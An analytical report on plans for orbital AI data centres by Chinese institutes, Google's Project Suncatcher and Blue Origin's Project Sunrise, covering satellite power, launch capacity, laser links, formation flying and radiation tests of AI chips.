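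The satellite weighs about 400 kg and generates up to 6 kW, or 15 watts per kilogram. Musk's calculations use 100 watts per kilogram, and van Berkel's estimate for SpaceX's Starlink V3 is more than three times the satellite's figure. At the satellite's ratio, the institute's full 16-gigawatt network would weigh more than a million tonnes. The comparison is a bit unfair to a small test satellite, because the weight of control computers, thrusters and radios grows much more slowly than a satellite's power. Even so, the institute would need to improve the ratio nearly sevenfold to reach Musk's optimistic assumption.

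张 gave the computing speed as 25,000 TOPS, or trillion operations per second. *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线运行 北京面向全国开放卫星在轨算力* (北京青年报, 2026) specified that these were operations on 4-bit numbers. Chips can usually do such coarse arithmetic several times faster than the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the figure probably overstates how fast the satellite would be at such work. Even if 25,000 TOPS counted in full as 25 petaflops, reaching 1,000 petaflops would take 40 satellites like Chenguang-1. Reaching the 2030 target of 400,000 petaflops would take 16,000, weighing 6,400 tonnes in total.

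Chenguang-1 has passed tests of its power, computing and cooling systems, and it has run four specialized AI models and two general ones for users including China Mobile's research institute. One of the specialized models monitors the satellite's condition to try to predict faults, according to 李 (2026), in *在轨验证“智驾”技术！中科天塔AI大模型随算力试验卫星出征太空*. The institute opened the satellite to outside users in late November 2026. 王 (2026) wrote in *北京发布太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台* that companies across China could use its power and cooling systems for experiments, as well as its processors.

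The institute appears to be behind on its plan to have its first computing constellation in place by the end of 2027. It has one satellite in orbit and plans to speed up development of a second-generation test satellite in 2027. It has been more successful at recruiting partners for its industrial consortium, which grew from 24 members to 54 in a year.

### Three-Body and the 2,800 satellites

Zhejiang Lab started earlier and with a more modest purpose. On 14 May 2025, a Long March 2D rocket launched the first 12 satellites of the lab's Three-Body Computing Constellation. It is named after the physics problem of predicting how three objects move under one another's gravity, which the lab uses as a metaphor for getting many partners to work together. The lab develops the computing technology but does not build or own satellites.

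The fastest of the 12 satellites can perform 744 trillion operations per second, according to *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (戴, 2026). Figures released at the launch put the group's total at 5 quadrillion operations per second, with 30 terabytes of storage and laser links of up to 100 gigabits per second between satellites. *建在太空的人工智能基础设施* (新浪网, 2026) called the group the first computing constellation to link its satellites all the way around an orbit. A task too large for one satellite can therefore go to its neighbors.

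By July 2026, Zhejiang Lab had installed 20 AI models on the satellites. They mostly analyze the satellites' own observations. On 12 November 2025, during routine imaging of northwestern China, a model detected a fire, classified it as probably burning straw, and marked the extent of the flames and smoke. In February 2026, three satellites together mapped frozen bodies of water, according to *三体计算星座* (蒋, 宁 and colleagues, 2026). They took the images, passed the data between them, ran the model and sent only the result to Earth.

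Astronomy shows most clearly why processing data in orbit can be worthwhile. Two of the satellites carry X-ray detectors that look for gamma-ray bursts, brief and very energetic explosions in distant galaxies. 戴 reported that identifying the bursts on board cuts the data sent to Earth from hundreds of megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes, and the processing time from hours to seconds. Other telescopes can then turn toward a burst before it fades. The lab says the model is right 99% of the time.

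None of this needs much computing. A single Nvidia H100, the chip that Starcloud flew, performs about 2,000 TOPS on 8-bit numbers. If Zhejiang Lab also counts 8-bit operations, as is common for satellite processors, its 12 satellites together have the computing power of two or three H100s. The full constellation of 1,000 satellites, at 1,000 POPS, would match about 500 H100s. At the earlier ratio of 80 chips per 100 kW, SpaceX could provide that much computing power with six or seven of its planned Starmind satellites.

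Three-Body wasn't designed to run chatbots for people on the ground, so this doesn't make it a failure. But reports that compare only the number of satellites, 1,000 against SpaceX's million, understate the difference between the two projects, because the gap in computing power is much wider.

Two more satellites joined Three-Body in July 2026, bringing the constellation to 14. They launched on the same rocket as Chenguang-1. One carries processors from the Chinese chip designer MetaX, and its makers described it as an important step toward using domestic chips in orbit, according to *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (汪 and 盛, 2026). The other is a weather satellite that produces forecasts on board. To reach 1,000 satellites by the end of 2032, Zhejiang Lab and its partners would need to add about 150 a year.

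The 2,800 satellites belong to ADA Space's Star Compute program. The program is easy to confuse with the Three-Body constellation because ADA Space helped build the 12 satellites launched in May 2025 and counts them as its first group. Electrical e-Library's *The space computing satellite constellation*, which reprinted SpaceNews' account, described the 12 as both the Three-Body constellation and the start of a network of 2,800. China Daily's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025) reported that Three-Body itself would have "thousands of satellites".

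ADA Space's ambitions are closer to Musk's. In November 2025 it announced that it had run Qwen3, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba, on its satellites. It has also used models in orbit to control machines on the ground, including a robot in a test with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. On 14 October 2026 it launched eight more satellites on a Zhuque-2E, a rocket from the private company LandSpace. According to *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* (Deng, 2026), they are meant to test training AI models in orbit and a liquid cooling system for about 10 kW of heat. That is more heat than Chenguang-1 could produce at full power, but only a tenth of what a 100 kW satellite would have to shed.

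The company wants about 1,000 satellites in commercial operation before 2030 and the rest before 2035. With 20 launched so far, it would need a flight like October's every nine or ten days until the end of 2029.

Other Chinese groups are also flying processors. According to Yicai's *China's CAS Space Sends AI Computing Power Satellite Into Space* (2026), CAS Space, which makes the Kinetica-1 rocket, launched an AI test satellite called S·AIDC-1 in September. Zhongke Tiansuan, a Beijing startup, aims to have 10,000 AI chips in orbit by 2030 with a solar array of one square kilometer, according to Caixin Global (2026). That array could generate roughly 400 megawatts, about 30 times what 10,000 H100s and their servers need, so the chip and array targets must belong to different stages of the project. Beijing officials say the city's organizations built or operate 39 satellites now in orbit with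 AI processing on board. Many of those are probably imaging satellites with a processor rather than data centers.

### China's rockets

China made 93 launches in 2025, a national record, while SpaceX made 170. The difference in tonnage was much greater. All launch providers except SpaceX, including those in China, Russia, Europe, India and the US, together put about 550 tonnes in orbit that year. Even if China had launched all of it, it would have averaged less than 6 tonnes per flight, compared with 13 for SpaceX.

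The Kinetica-1 rocket is a good way to launch a 400 kg test satellite, but it is far too small for building a gigawatt data center. Its first 15 flights, from July 2022 to July 2026, carried 110 satellites with a total mass of just over 16 tonnes (Hu and Song, 2026, *China Launches Three Test Satellites for Space-Based AI Computing*), which a single Falcon 9 could lift.

Partial counts for 2026 do not suggest a large jump in Chinese launches. China had made 23 attempts by the spring, three of them failures, according to ISS Tracker's *Jielong-3 launches internet test satellite, Kinetica-1 lofts 8 remote sensing sats* (2026). The Long March series made its 665th flight on 25 August, according to Xinhua's *China launches 7 new satellites* (2026). It made its 675th on 5 November, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Advances Orbital Intelligence with Dual Launches of Defense and Edge Computing*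 (2026), a rate of about one flight a week. Commercial rockets add to that rate, but SpaceX alone launched three times a week in the first half of the year.

China's main disadvantage is its late start on reusable rockets. In December 2025, LandSpace's Zhuque-3 and the state-built Long March 12A both reached orbit on their first flights but lost their boosters during landing attempts. In January, Chen described the lack of a successful test as China's key bottleneck. The Tianlong-3, another commercial rocket with a booster designed for reuse, failed on its first flight in the spring. In August, CASC's party committee still listed reusable and heavy rockets among the technologies the company had to master.

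A successful landing would not close the gap soon. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and did not reach about 100 launches a year until 2023. Chinese companies may take less time, because they can copy a method SpaceX has already proved and several are trying at once, but they still have to build the factories, launch pads and fleets of boosters. CASC wants a reusable rocket that can lift 20 tonnes to low Earth orbit and a second rocket, probably the Long March 9, that can lift 100 tonnes. It also plans new launch pads at Jiuquan, on Hainan and along the east coast.

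Data centers would also have to compete for space on those rockets. China is building two large internet constellations and is behind on both, and Chinese organizations have filed for about 200,000 more satellites.

### What 16 gigawatts would weigh

The Beijing institute's plan makes the launch problem easy to calculate. At 100 watts per kilogram,

16,000,000,000 W ÷ 100 W/kg = 160,000,000 kg, or 160,000 tonnes.

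Putting this in orbit would take China 291 years at 550 tonnes a year, which is more than it launched in 2025. If its real 2025 total was nearer 400 tonnes, it would take 400 years at that rate. SpaceX would need 72 years at its 2025 rate, so no existing fleet could carry out the plan, which depends on rockets that China has yet to fly.

Launching 160,000 tonnes on CASC's planned rockets would take 8,000 flights at 20 tonnes each, or 1,600 at 100 tonnes. The actual number would be higher, because rockets carry less to a near-polar orbit at 700 to 800 km than to the lower orbits for which companies usually quote capacity. If the institute launched everything between 2031 and 2035, it would have to average 32,000 tonnes a year. Even with a rocket that carries 100 tonnes, that would take 320 flights a year, nearly one a day, while China was still learning to operate it.

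China's annual launch tonnage would have to rise at least 58-fold from its 2025 level to reach the average rate. Reaching it by 2033 would require growth of about 66% a year for eight years, whereas SpaceX's tonnage grew 30% in 2025. If the hardware lasted only five years, like SpaceX's internet satellites, the institute would have to keep launching 32,000 tonnes a year after 2035 to replace it.

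The institute could reduce the total weight by building lighter satellites, but not by enough. Even at 200 watts per kilogram, twice Musk's optimistic figure, the network would weigh 80,000 tonnes. A much smaller network is more plausible. China could conceivably launch 1,000 tonnes over several years in the 2030s, though it would be difficult. At 100 watts per kilogram, those satellites would supply 100 megawatts, enough for a respectable data center on Earth and by far the largest in space, but less than 1% of what the institute announced.

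The smaller constellations look much more feasible. If each satellite weighed as much as Chenguang-1, the 1,000 Three-Body satellites would total 400 tonnes, and ADA Space's 2,800 satellites would total 1,120 tonnes. China could launch that much over several years with its existing rockets, if the internet constellations left enough launches available. A lack of money or customers could still stop these projects, but a lack of launch capacity probably wouldn't.

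### What state backing can and cannot do

In 人民日报's *太空算力，将数据中心搬上天* (2026), Guo Liang of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, called launch capacity and cost the key physical bottleneck to large-scale deployment of orbital computing. He also said China was behind in powerful chips that can withstand radiation, and that foreign suppliers could cut off some components. The MetaX processors now in orbit are an attempt to fix that, but they will need to run for years before anyone knows how well they hold up.

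Guo saw China's advantage in its ability to coordinate a whole industry, with state organizations doing the groundwork and private companies supplying the rest. In June 2026 the government approved a center to bring rocket makers, satellite makers, chip factories and AI companies together, according to Tom's Hardware's *China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers*. This coordination helps when each company's product is useless without the others. China also makes nearly every part of a satellite at home, usually in large numbers and at low cost, which should help it limit the cost of orbital data centers once it can launch them cheaply.

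State backing also gives projects more time to find a use. Wang Jian, who runs Zhejiang Lab, said in July that there was no hurry to decide what Three-Body was for, because the value of infrastructure lies in what others later do with it. He could be right, but a startup that depends on venture capital could hardly tell its investors the same thing, and neither could SpaceX's rivals that have to pay for each launch out of limited funds.

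China also benefits from not depending on SpaceX, though it had little choice. American export controls in practice keep Chinese satellites off American rockets, so a Chinese data center company can't use Starship however cheap it becomes. But SpaceX also can't charge the company more or delay its launches to put SpaceX's own satellites first. Until Chinese rockets improve, this trade-off is less favorable than it sounds, because companies that depend on SpaceX, such as Google and Starcloud, can already launch on the world's most frequently flown rocket.

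The weakest part of China's case for orbital data centers is its need for them. Musk gave an electricity shortage as his reason for going to orbit, but he said China was an exception. China's data centers used 196 terawatt-hours in 2025, People's Daily reported, or about 2% of the country's electricity. The institute's 16-gigawatt network would supply 140 terawatt-hours a year if it ran continuously. But in 2024, China installed 277 gigawatts of solar panels on the ground. If those produce 15% of their maximum on average, they supply an average of about 42 gigawatts, more than twice as much as the orbital network would. China would need batteries and power lines to use that energy in data centers at night, but it can already build both.

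Chinese officials cite pressure on power, land and cooling, but they also have strategic reasons for pursuing orbital computing. Zhao Ce, an official at the industry ministry, described it as a key area of competition between major powers, and People's Daily gave the limited supply of orbits and radio frequencies as a reason to move early. The government may therefore keep paying for test satellites even if orbital computing never becomes cheaper than computing on the ground, though launching 160,000 tonnes would be much harder to justify for strategic reasons alone.

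## Google's Project Suncatcher

Google is in almost the opposite position from the Chinese projects because it has no rocket but designs its own AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and runs large numbers of them in data centers on the ground. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, three months before SpaceX bought xAI, and compared the project to its earlier long-term bets on self-driving cars and quantum computing.

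In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues started from a future in which most AI computing happens in space and worked back to a first goal: a group of satellites that performs about as well as a data center on Earth. They examined how to connect the satellites and keep them in formation, how radiation affects TPUs, and whether launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram. They concluded that neither physics nor cost rules the idea out. According to Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025), Google still had to solve problems with cooling, fast links to the ground and reliability in orbit.

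### Why the satellites would fly close together

Google would launch many separate satellites and connect them with lasers, whereas the Beijing institute wants to dock modules into huge structures so that cables can connect the chips. Google decided against any structure too big for one rocket because robots or astronauts would have to assemble it, it would be harder to steer away from debris, and the frame holding it together would add weight.

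Those lasers would have to carry far more data than the ones satellites use now. In Google's data centers, each TPU exchanges hundreds of gigabits per second with its neighbors. Commercial laser terminals for satellites carry between 1 and 100 gigabits per second, which all the chips on a satellite would have to share. Google estimated that each link between satellites needs about 10 terabits per second, 100 times what the fastest of those terminals can carry.

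Data centers on the ground already have equipment that sends many slightly different colors of infrared light down one path, with each color carrying its own stream of data. With 24 colors at 400 gigabits per second each, a single beam carries 9.6 terabits per second. But the receiver needs about 240 microwatts of light to read all 24 colors, and a long-distance satellite link typically delivers about one microwatt.

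The light is so faint because even a perfect laser beam spreads out. A beam from a telescope 10 cm across, the size assumed in the paper, grows to a circle at least 95 meters in radius after 5,000 km, and a receiver of the same size catches only a sliver of it. At twice the distance the light covers four times the area, so the received power falls with the square of the distance:

received power = constant ÷ distance²

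With a 5-watt laser, a receiver 5,000 km away collects at most 1.6 microwatts. At 300 km, it collects about 278 times as much (5,000 ÷ 300, squared), or roughly 440 microwatts. That is enough for the data center equipment, and Google gives about 300 km as the maximum distance for using all 24 colors.

The inverse-square law alone would let the satellites fly hundreds of kilometers apart, but Google wants them much closer so that it can fit more beams between them. Below about 5 km, a 10 cm telescope already catches most of the light, so moving closer hardly increases the power. Shorter distances do allow smaller telescopes, several of which fit in the space of one. Four 5 cm telescopes would work at 1.25 km, and sixteen 2.5 cm telescopes at 320 meters. At 9.6 terabits per second per beam, sixteen beams would carry about 154 terabits per second.

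Short distances also reduce delay. Light takes a millisecond to cover 300 km but less than a millionth of a second to cover 200 meters. Delay matters in training large models because chips may sit idle while they wait for one another's results.

In a bench test, Google's engineers used off-the-shelf parts to send 800 gigabits per second in each direction across a short gap. That is eight times the speed of one of Starlink's laser links, although Starlink's work over distances of up to 5,400 km, and about a twelfth of what one 24-color beam should carry. The test didn't require keeping a beam pointed at a moving satellite. A 5 km link needs a pointing accuracy of about one millionth of a radian, or 5 mm at that distance. Commercial satellite terminals already achieve that angular accuracy over thousands of kilometers, so pointing is probably not the hardest part.

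### How the formation would hold together

The paper's example cluster has 81 satellites at an altitude of 650 km, all within 1 km of the central one. Neighboring satellites would be roughly 100 to 200 meters apart. The cluster would lie in the plane of a dawn-dusk orbit, which faces the Sun, so the satellites would not shade one another.

Flying 81 satellites this close together sounds as if it would take constant steering, but gravity does most of the work. Each satellite follows its own slightly oval path around Earth. At its highest point it moves a little more slowly than the satellite in the center and falls behind, and at its lowest point it moves faster and pulls ahead. Seen from the center, it traces a small ellipse once per orbit, twice as long as it is high:

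height above the center = A × sin(2πt/T)

distance ahead of the center = 2A × cos(2πt/T)

Here t is time, T is the time the cluster takes to circle Earth (about 98 minutes), and A sets the size of the ellipse. For the outermost satellites, A is 500 meters, so they rise and fall by 500 meters and move up to 1 km ahead of or behind the cluster's center. All the orbits have the same average height and therefore the same period, so after each orbit every satellite returns to its starting position in the cluster without using fuel.

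This would be exactly true if Earth were a perfect sphere with no atmosphere. Earth's bulge at the equator, which keeps the orbit aligned with the Sun, also slowly distorts the cluster. Google found that changing the ratio of the ellipses' axes from 2:1 to 2:1.0037 removes most of the distortion. To correct the rest, a satellite 1 km from the center would need to change its velocity by less than 3 meters per second a year, which is very little for a satellite. The estimate leaves out air drag, which slows satellites unequally if they differ in weight or in the angle of their panels.

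The formation needs extremely precise control, though the fuel for it may be cheap. If one satellite's average height is off by a single meter, its orbital period changes slightly and it drifts about 9 meters along the orbit on every lap. After a day it has moved 139 meters, about the distance to the next satellite. Working thrusters could correct this by changing the satellite's speed by half a millimeter per second. A satellite with dead thrusters would drift among its neighbors within days, and the others would have to avoid it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose using machine learning to help control the formation, and mention that satellites could also swing slightly out of the plane to make collisions less likely.

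Google's Suncatcher paper leaves the size of each satellite open. SpaceX's Starmind satellites would be about 76 meters wide. If Google's were that wide and flew 100 meters apart, their panels could come within 24 meters of each other. Google could avoid this with a squarer layout, since the 245 square meters of panels that a 100 kW satellite needs would fit in a square less than 16 meters on a side. It could also space the satellites farther apart and accept fewer beams.

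A cluster would be small compared with data centers on the ground. At 100 kilowatts per satellite, its 81 satellites would supply about 8 megawatts, and a gigawatt would take more than 120 clusters. Google does not expect laser links to Earth to be as fast as those between satellites. According to the paper, the fastest link so far between LEO and the ground is 200 gigabits per second, which NASA's TBIRD mission reached in 2023. That might be enough even for training, since 60 terabytes of text, roughly what it takes to train a large language model, would reach the satellites in 40 minutes, or about four passes over a ground station, though video would take far longer.

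### TPUs in a proton beam

Google also tested whether its chips could survive radiation in orbit. It took a Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU, and the server that controls it to a particle accelerator at the University of California, Davis. Engineers fired 67-million-electronvolt protons at the chip while it ran memory tests, calculations and a language model. No results from such a test on this kind of chip had been published before.

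Besides causing single-particle errors, radiation does damage that builds up with the total dose, measured in rads (one rad is 0.01 joules absorbed per kilogram). Google expected a chip in its chosen orbit, shielded by the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminum, to absorb about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. At full strength, the accelerator delivered that five-year dose in 45 seconds.

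The high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor, was the first part to show signs of damage. Its test results became irregular after a total dose of 2,000 rad, about 2.7 times the dose expected over five years. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, 20 times the expected dose, when Google ended the test. The accumulated dose had not caused any permanent failure by then.

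This margin is comfortable, but it depends on the shielding. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kg per square meter, so enclosing a full-size server rack in it would add roughly 230 kg. The satellite's own structure could provide some of that shielding. Google also exposed only one chip to 15,000 rad, and chips can vary in how much radiation they tolerate.

The errors from single particles are more of a problem. Google measured how much radiation it took, on average, to cause one error of each type. Dividing by 150 rad a year gives the rate to expect in orbit from a chip or server that runs all the time:

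| Error | Average dose per error | Expected time between errors |
|---|---|---|
| TPU silently gives a wrong result | 17 rad | 6 weeks |
| TPU memory error that the chip detects but can't correct | 44 rad | 3.5 months |
| Server crash caused by its memory | 400 rad | 2.7 years |
| Server crash caused by its processor | 450 rad | 3 years |
| TPU crash | 5,000 rad | 33 years |

Silent errors are the worst kind because they go unnoticed, but they hardly matter for inference. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip answering one question per second would give about one corrupted answer in 3 million. Users of language models already tolerate far more mistakes than that.

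Training is different because one wrong number can spread to every chip working on the model. If 10,000 chips trained a model together, each with a silent error every six weeks, one of them would make an error about every six minutes. Some errors would do no harm, and software can catch others by checking results or undo them by returning to an earlier copy of the model. But Google acknowledged that it still has to study how much the errors would harm training and how well these defenses work.

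Training is the main reason to fly satellites 100 meters apart with very fast links, but it is also the job that radiation disrupts most. Inference may be the easier business in orbit, and for many models a satellite could do it on its own chips, without the formation that is the most original part of Google's design.

A chip that survives the accelerator test's proton beam could still fail in orbit, and only a flight can show whether it will. Cosmic rays also include heavy atomic nuclei, which deposit much more energy than protons when they hit a chip. They are more likely to cause a short circuit that destroys the chip unless the power is cut quickly.

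### The October 2026 prototype

Google hired Planet, which operates a large fleet of Earth-imaging satellites, to build the first test hardware. They originally planned to launch two satellites by early 2027 that would fly in tandem and exchange data over fast links. They launched one satellite first, on 1 October 2026, on a SpaceX rideshare flight called Transporter-18 (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). The same Falcon 9 carried more than 100 other spacecraft.

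The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*, described a cooling system of heat pipes and radiators. A heat pipe is a sealed tube containing a little liquid, which evaporates at the hot end, next to the chip. The vapor carries the heat to the cold end, where it condenses and flows back through a wick. Heat pipes need no pump, which is an advantage on a satellite that nobody can repair. Google's design paper had already called for passive cooling for this reason.

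Press reports differ on how long the chips can run. Quiroz-Gutierrez cited an NPR report from launch day that said they run for 15 minutes at a time, then take a break to cool down. Four weeks later, TechCrunch reported that the satellite generates up to 1 kW, so it can run only one of its four TPUs at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026). *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (凤凰网, 2026) also gave 20 minutes but attributed the limit to heat.

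Power most likely limits the number of chips, and heat most likely limits how long they can run. One kilowatt has to supply the TPUs, the server and the rest of the satellite, which would leave enough for one chip. The 20-minute figure is probably more accurate than the 15-minute one, which may have been a cautious plan, because it dates from after Google had switched on and tested the satellite. The batteries could also be a limit, since a Google engineer wrote that the model ran on stored solar energy.

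Running in bursts lets a satellite get by with a small radiator, because the metal around the chip soaks up heat during the burst and sheds it over the rest of the orbit. Using a full kilowatt for 20 minutes would produce 1.2 million joules, enough to warm 40 kg of aluminum by about 33 °C. Shedding the same kilowatt continuously would take only about 1.4 square meters of two-sided radiator at 27 °C. So the 20-minute limit comes from Google and Planet's decision to build a small satellite for a first test, and doesn't mean that cooling TPUs in space is impractical. The Beijing institute's Chenguang-1 generates up to six times as much power.

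### A haiku from orbit

Google tested the satellite's systems for about three weeks before trying a language model on it. In late October it prompted Gemma 4, one of its open models, to write a haiku in the voice of a TPU orbiting Earth. The satellite sent back the poem, which ended with the line "Starlight feeds my core", as it passed over Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. Google then asked for limericks and for reports on the satellite's own systems. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had launched the satellite, replied "Cool" to the news.

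In *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (2026), Google called the prototype's response the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit. The claim is narrow because Starcloud had run an earlier Gemma model on an Nvidia chip in orbit in 2025, and ADA Space had run Alibaba's Qwen3 there. Google's test was new in that Google had made both the chip and the model.

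The haiku shows that a TPU and its server can survive the vibration of a launch, start up in a vacuum and do useful work, but it is little evidence of how long they will last. In mid-November Google was still describing the satellite as operating as expected. The heat and radiation tests it announced after the haiku are the more important part of the mission.

The satellite is due to run experiments for about a year. With the shielding Google assumed, the chips would absorb about 150 rad in that time, less than a tenth of the dose at which the memory started to malfunction in the accelerator, so the flight is unlikely to show how the chips wear out.

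The prototype can't measure the rate of silent errors very precisely either. If the satellite manages a 20-minute burst on every orbit, one chip would run about a fifth of the time and, at the rate from the accelerator test, make only about two silent errors in the year. If Google saw one error or four, it could not tell whether its estimate was right. But thirty errors, or a chip destroyed by a cosmic ray, would mean that the accelerator test had missed something serious.

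The cooling test is also limited, because a satellite that runs for only 20 minutes at a time can't show that a rack of TPUs will stay cool while running day and night. Google can still check that heat pipes work in weightlessness and that its computer models predict the chip's temperature correctly, which would help it design a bigger system. With only one satellite in orbit, Google hasn't yet tested the formation or the laser links, the features that most distinguish its design from SpaceX's.

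### Two satellites in 2027 and a rack in 2029

Stanciuc reported that Google plans to launch two satellites in 2027 if the chips hold up. They would generate more power than the first satellite and test laser links between each other. This plan restores most of the mission Google and Planet announced in 2025, but the launch would be somewhat later than first planned unless it happens at the very start of the year.

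Two satellites are enough to test most of what a link needs. Google could start them far apart and move them closer to test whether the data speed rises as the paper predicts, and it could try to keep them a few hundred meters apart for months. The results might not carry over to the full cluster of 81 satellites, where a satellite in the middle would have eight close neighbors and need separate lasers for each one it linked to directly. It would also have many more satellites to avoid when something went wrong.

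The next step is much larger. On 19 November 2026, Blue Origin announced that Google had chosen its New Glenn rocket to launch several Suncatcher satellites in the first quarter of 2029. Each would carry about as much computing power as a rack of servers in a data center, according to The Express Tribune's *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026). They would fly in nearly constant sunlight, letting Google test whether solar power can support heavy computing without long breaks.

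A rack of current AI servers needs on the order of 100 kW, about a hundred times what the prototype generates. Google would have about two and a half years to go from one chip running in 20-minute bursts to a full rack running continuously, with only the 2027 pair in between, so delays seem likely. SpaceX has an easier path to satellites of this size if its Starlink V3 really generates about 100 kW already.

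It isn't obvious why several satellites of this kind need a heavy rocket, but weight may be one reason, since early satellites are usually heavier than their designers would like. At Chenguang-1's 15 watts per kilogram, each would weigh almost 7 tonnes, and three would be too heavy for a Falcon 9 that keeps enough fuel to land its booster. At Musk's figure of 100 watts per kilogram, each would weigh a tonne, and a Falcon 9 could carry many. Google may also want a heavy rocket's extra room for folded panels and radiators.

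Another possible reason is that Google wants a second supplier. In its design paper, Google expected competition from Blue Origin and others to lower SpaceX's launch prices, and a contract with Google helps Blue Origin compete. The choice carries some risk because a New Glenn rocket exploded on its launchpad in May 2026, but Google's schedule gives Blue Origin more than two years to recover. Blue Origin is also planning its own data center satellites, so both of Google's launch suppliers would be its competitors.

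Google's schedule looks slow compared with SpaceX's. SpaceX hopes to start deploying Starmind as early as 2028, with satellites about as powerful as those Google would launch in 2029. SpaceX has permission for a million satellites, while Google has not announced a constellation on that scale. In its own analysis, Google did not expect launch to become cheap enough until about 2035, so it has little reason to build thousands of satellites before then. If SpaceX proves before then that orbital data centers make money, Google will have to catch up with a company that controls the cheapest rockets.

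Google's main advantage is that it designs its own chips, while SpaceX is short of chips. Google has designed its TPUs for more than a decade and has tested them in a particle accelerator and in orbit, though it still depends on outside factories to manufacture them. If launch became cheap for everyone, Google would be better placed than most of SpaceX's other rivals to supply enough chips for orbital data centers.

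### Alphabet's stake in SpaceX

Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns part of SpaceX. In January 2015, Google and the fund manager Fidelity together invested $1 billion for just under 10% of the company. Before the merger with xAI, press reports generally put Alphabet's stake at 6 to 7%. SpaceX paid for xAI with new shares equal to a quarter of its existing ones, which cut every earlier shareholder's percentage by a fifth. That would have left Alphabet with 4.8 to 5.6%. SpaceX's later sale of shares to the public reduced that stake slightly, so Alphabet probably owns about 5% now, unless it has sold shares.

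At the merged company's February valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth about $62 billion, almost certainly many times what Google has spent on Suncatcher. If orbital computing makes SpaceX much more valuable, Alphabet gains even if Google's own satellites never earn anything.

The stake helps Google much less as a launch customer. Musk controls SpaceX, so Alphabet can't use its shares to demand lower prices or earlier flights. Alphabet would also recover little of its launch spending as a shareholder. If SpaceX made a $50 million profit launching Google's satellites, Alphabet's share would be about $2.5 million.

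## Blue Origin's Project Sunrise and the New Glenn rocket

Google chose Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket to launch its 2029 satellites, but Blue Origin also wants to use New Glenn to launch its own data centers. It had not announced this plan when SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. About six weeks later, on 19 March, it asked the FCC for permission to launch up to 51,600 data center satellites, a constellation it calls Project Sunrise. Of the American companies planning orbital data centers, only Blue Origin and SpaceX have a large reusable rocket. But New Glenn has flown just three times, most recently in April 2026.

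### What was known in February

At a technology conference in Italy in October 2025, Jeff Bezos called orbital data centers the "next step" in moving industry off Earth. He predicted that they would become cheaper than data centers on the ground "in the next couple of decades", GeekWire reported. Four months later, Musk estimated two to three years. Bezos was more cautious even though he also owns a rocket company and had as much reason to be optimistic. His forecast is much closer to those of Deutsche Bank and Google, which expected orbital computing to become competitive in the 2030s.

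The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that a team at Blue Origin had worked on orbital data centers for more than a year. The clearest public sign of the company's interest was TeraWave, a planned communications network of 5,408 satellites that it announced on 21 January 2026. Of these, 5,280 would fly at about 520 to 540 km and provide up to 144 gigabits per second by radio, according to Particle.news' *Blue Origin Unveils TeraWave*. The other 128 would fly between about 8,000 and 24,200 km and use lasers to carry up to 6 terabits per second.

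Blue Origin designed TeraWave for about 100,000 customers, mostly businesses, governments and data centers, Altagrove reported. Starlink sells mainly to households and has millions of subscribers. TeraWave moves data but does no computing, so in February Blue Origin looked more like a supplier to orbital data centers than a competitor. Blue Origin plans to start launching TeraWave in the last quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Seeks FCC Authority for Orbital Data Center* (2026).

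### What Blue Origin asked for in March

Project Sunrise would use sun-synchronous orbits at altitudes of 500 to 1,800 km, with 300 to 1,000 satellites in each orbital plane, according to Blue Origin's *Application* (2026). ISS Tracker's *Blue Origin joins the orbital data center race* gave the spacing between planes as 5 to 10 km. At 10 km spacing, 131 planes would fit, with an average of 394 satellites each.

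Satellites in the same orbital plane would fly roughly 45 to 170 km apart. That is within the 300 km range of Google's fastest laser links but too far for the many parallel beams Google plans to use between neighboring satellites. Sunrise would therefore suit inference better than training large models.

If the satellites follow the line between day and night, those above about 1,400 km never enter Earth's shadow and need little battery capacity. However, Earth's magnetic field traps energetic protons in a belt that begins at around 1,000 km, so chips at 1,800 km would absorb far more radiation than Google's would at 650 km. Rockets also carry less mass to higher orbits.

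Blue Origin would send nearly all of Sunrise's data by laser to TeraWave or other satellite networks, which would relay it to the ground. The satellites would use radio only for commands, tracking and reports on their condition. Blue Origin offered to use these radio frequencies on a "non-interference, unprotected basis", meaning it would have to avoid interfering with other operators and could not claim protection from their interference.

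Sunrise therefore depends on TeraWave, a second constellation that Blue Origin has yet to launch, unless the company rents capacity from someone else. TeraWave should be fast enough for text. If each of its 128 high satellites sent 6 terabits per second to the ground and Sunrise used all of it, each data center satellite would get about 15 gigabits per second. That is enough to carry hundreds of thousands of short answers per second, far more than the chips on one satellite could produce. Sending a question and its answer through the highest satellites would add about 0.3 seconds of delay.

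Blue Origin gave much the same reason for the project as Musk had. It wrote that demand for AI computing was running into shortages on the ground, and that orbital data centers would add capacity without drawing on electricity grids or water supplies. It said they would complement data centers on Earth and that it would serve "the broad AI data center market".

The company also wrote that free sunlight and the absence of land costs "fundamentally lower the marginal cost of compute capacity". The marginal cost here is the cost of running a satellite already in orbit. It excludes the cost of building and launching the satellite, which is the main reason to doubt that orbital computing can be profitable. Dwarkesh Patel told Musk that energy is only 10 to 15% of the cost of a data center on the ground. If that is right, free power can't make up for expensive launches. Blue Origin gave no estimate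 of the total cost.

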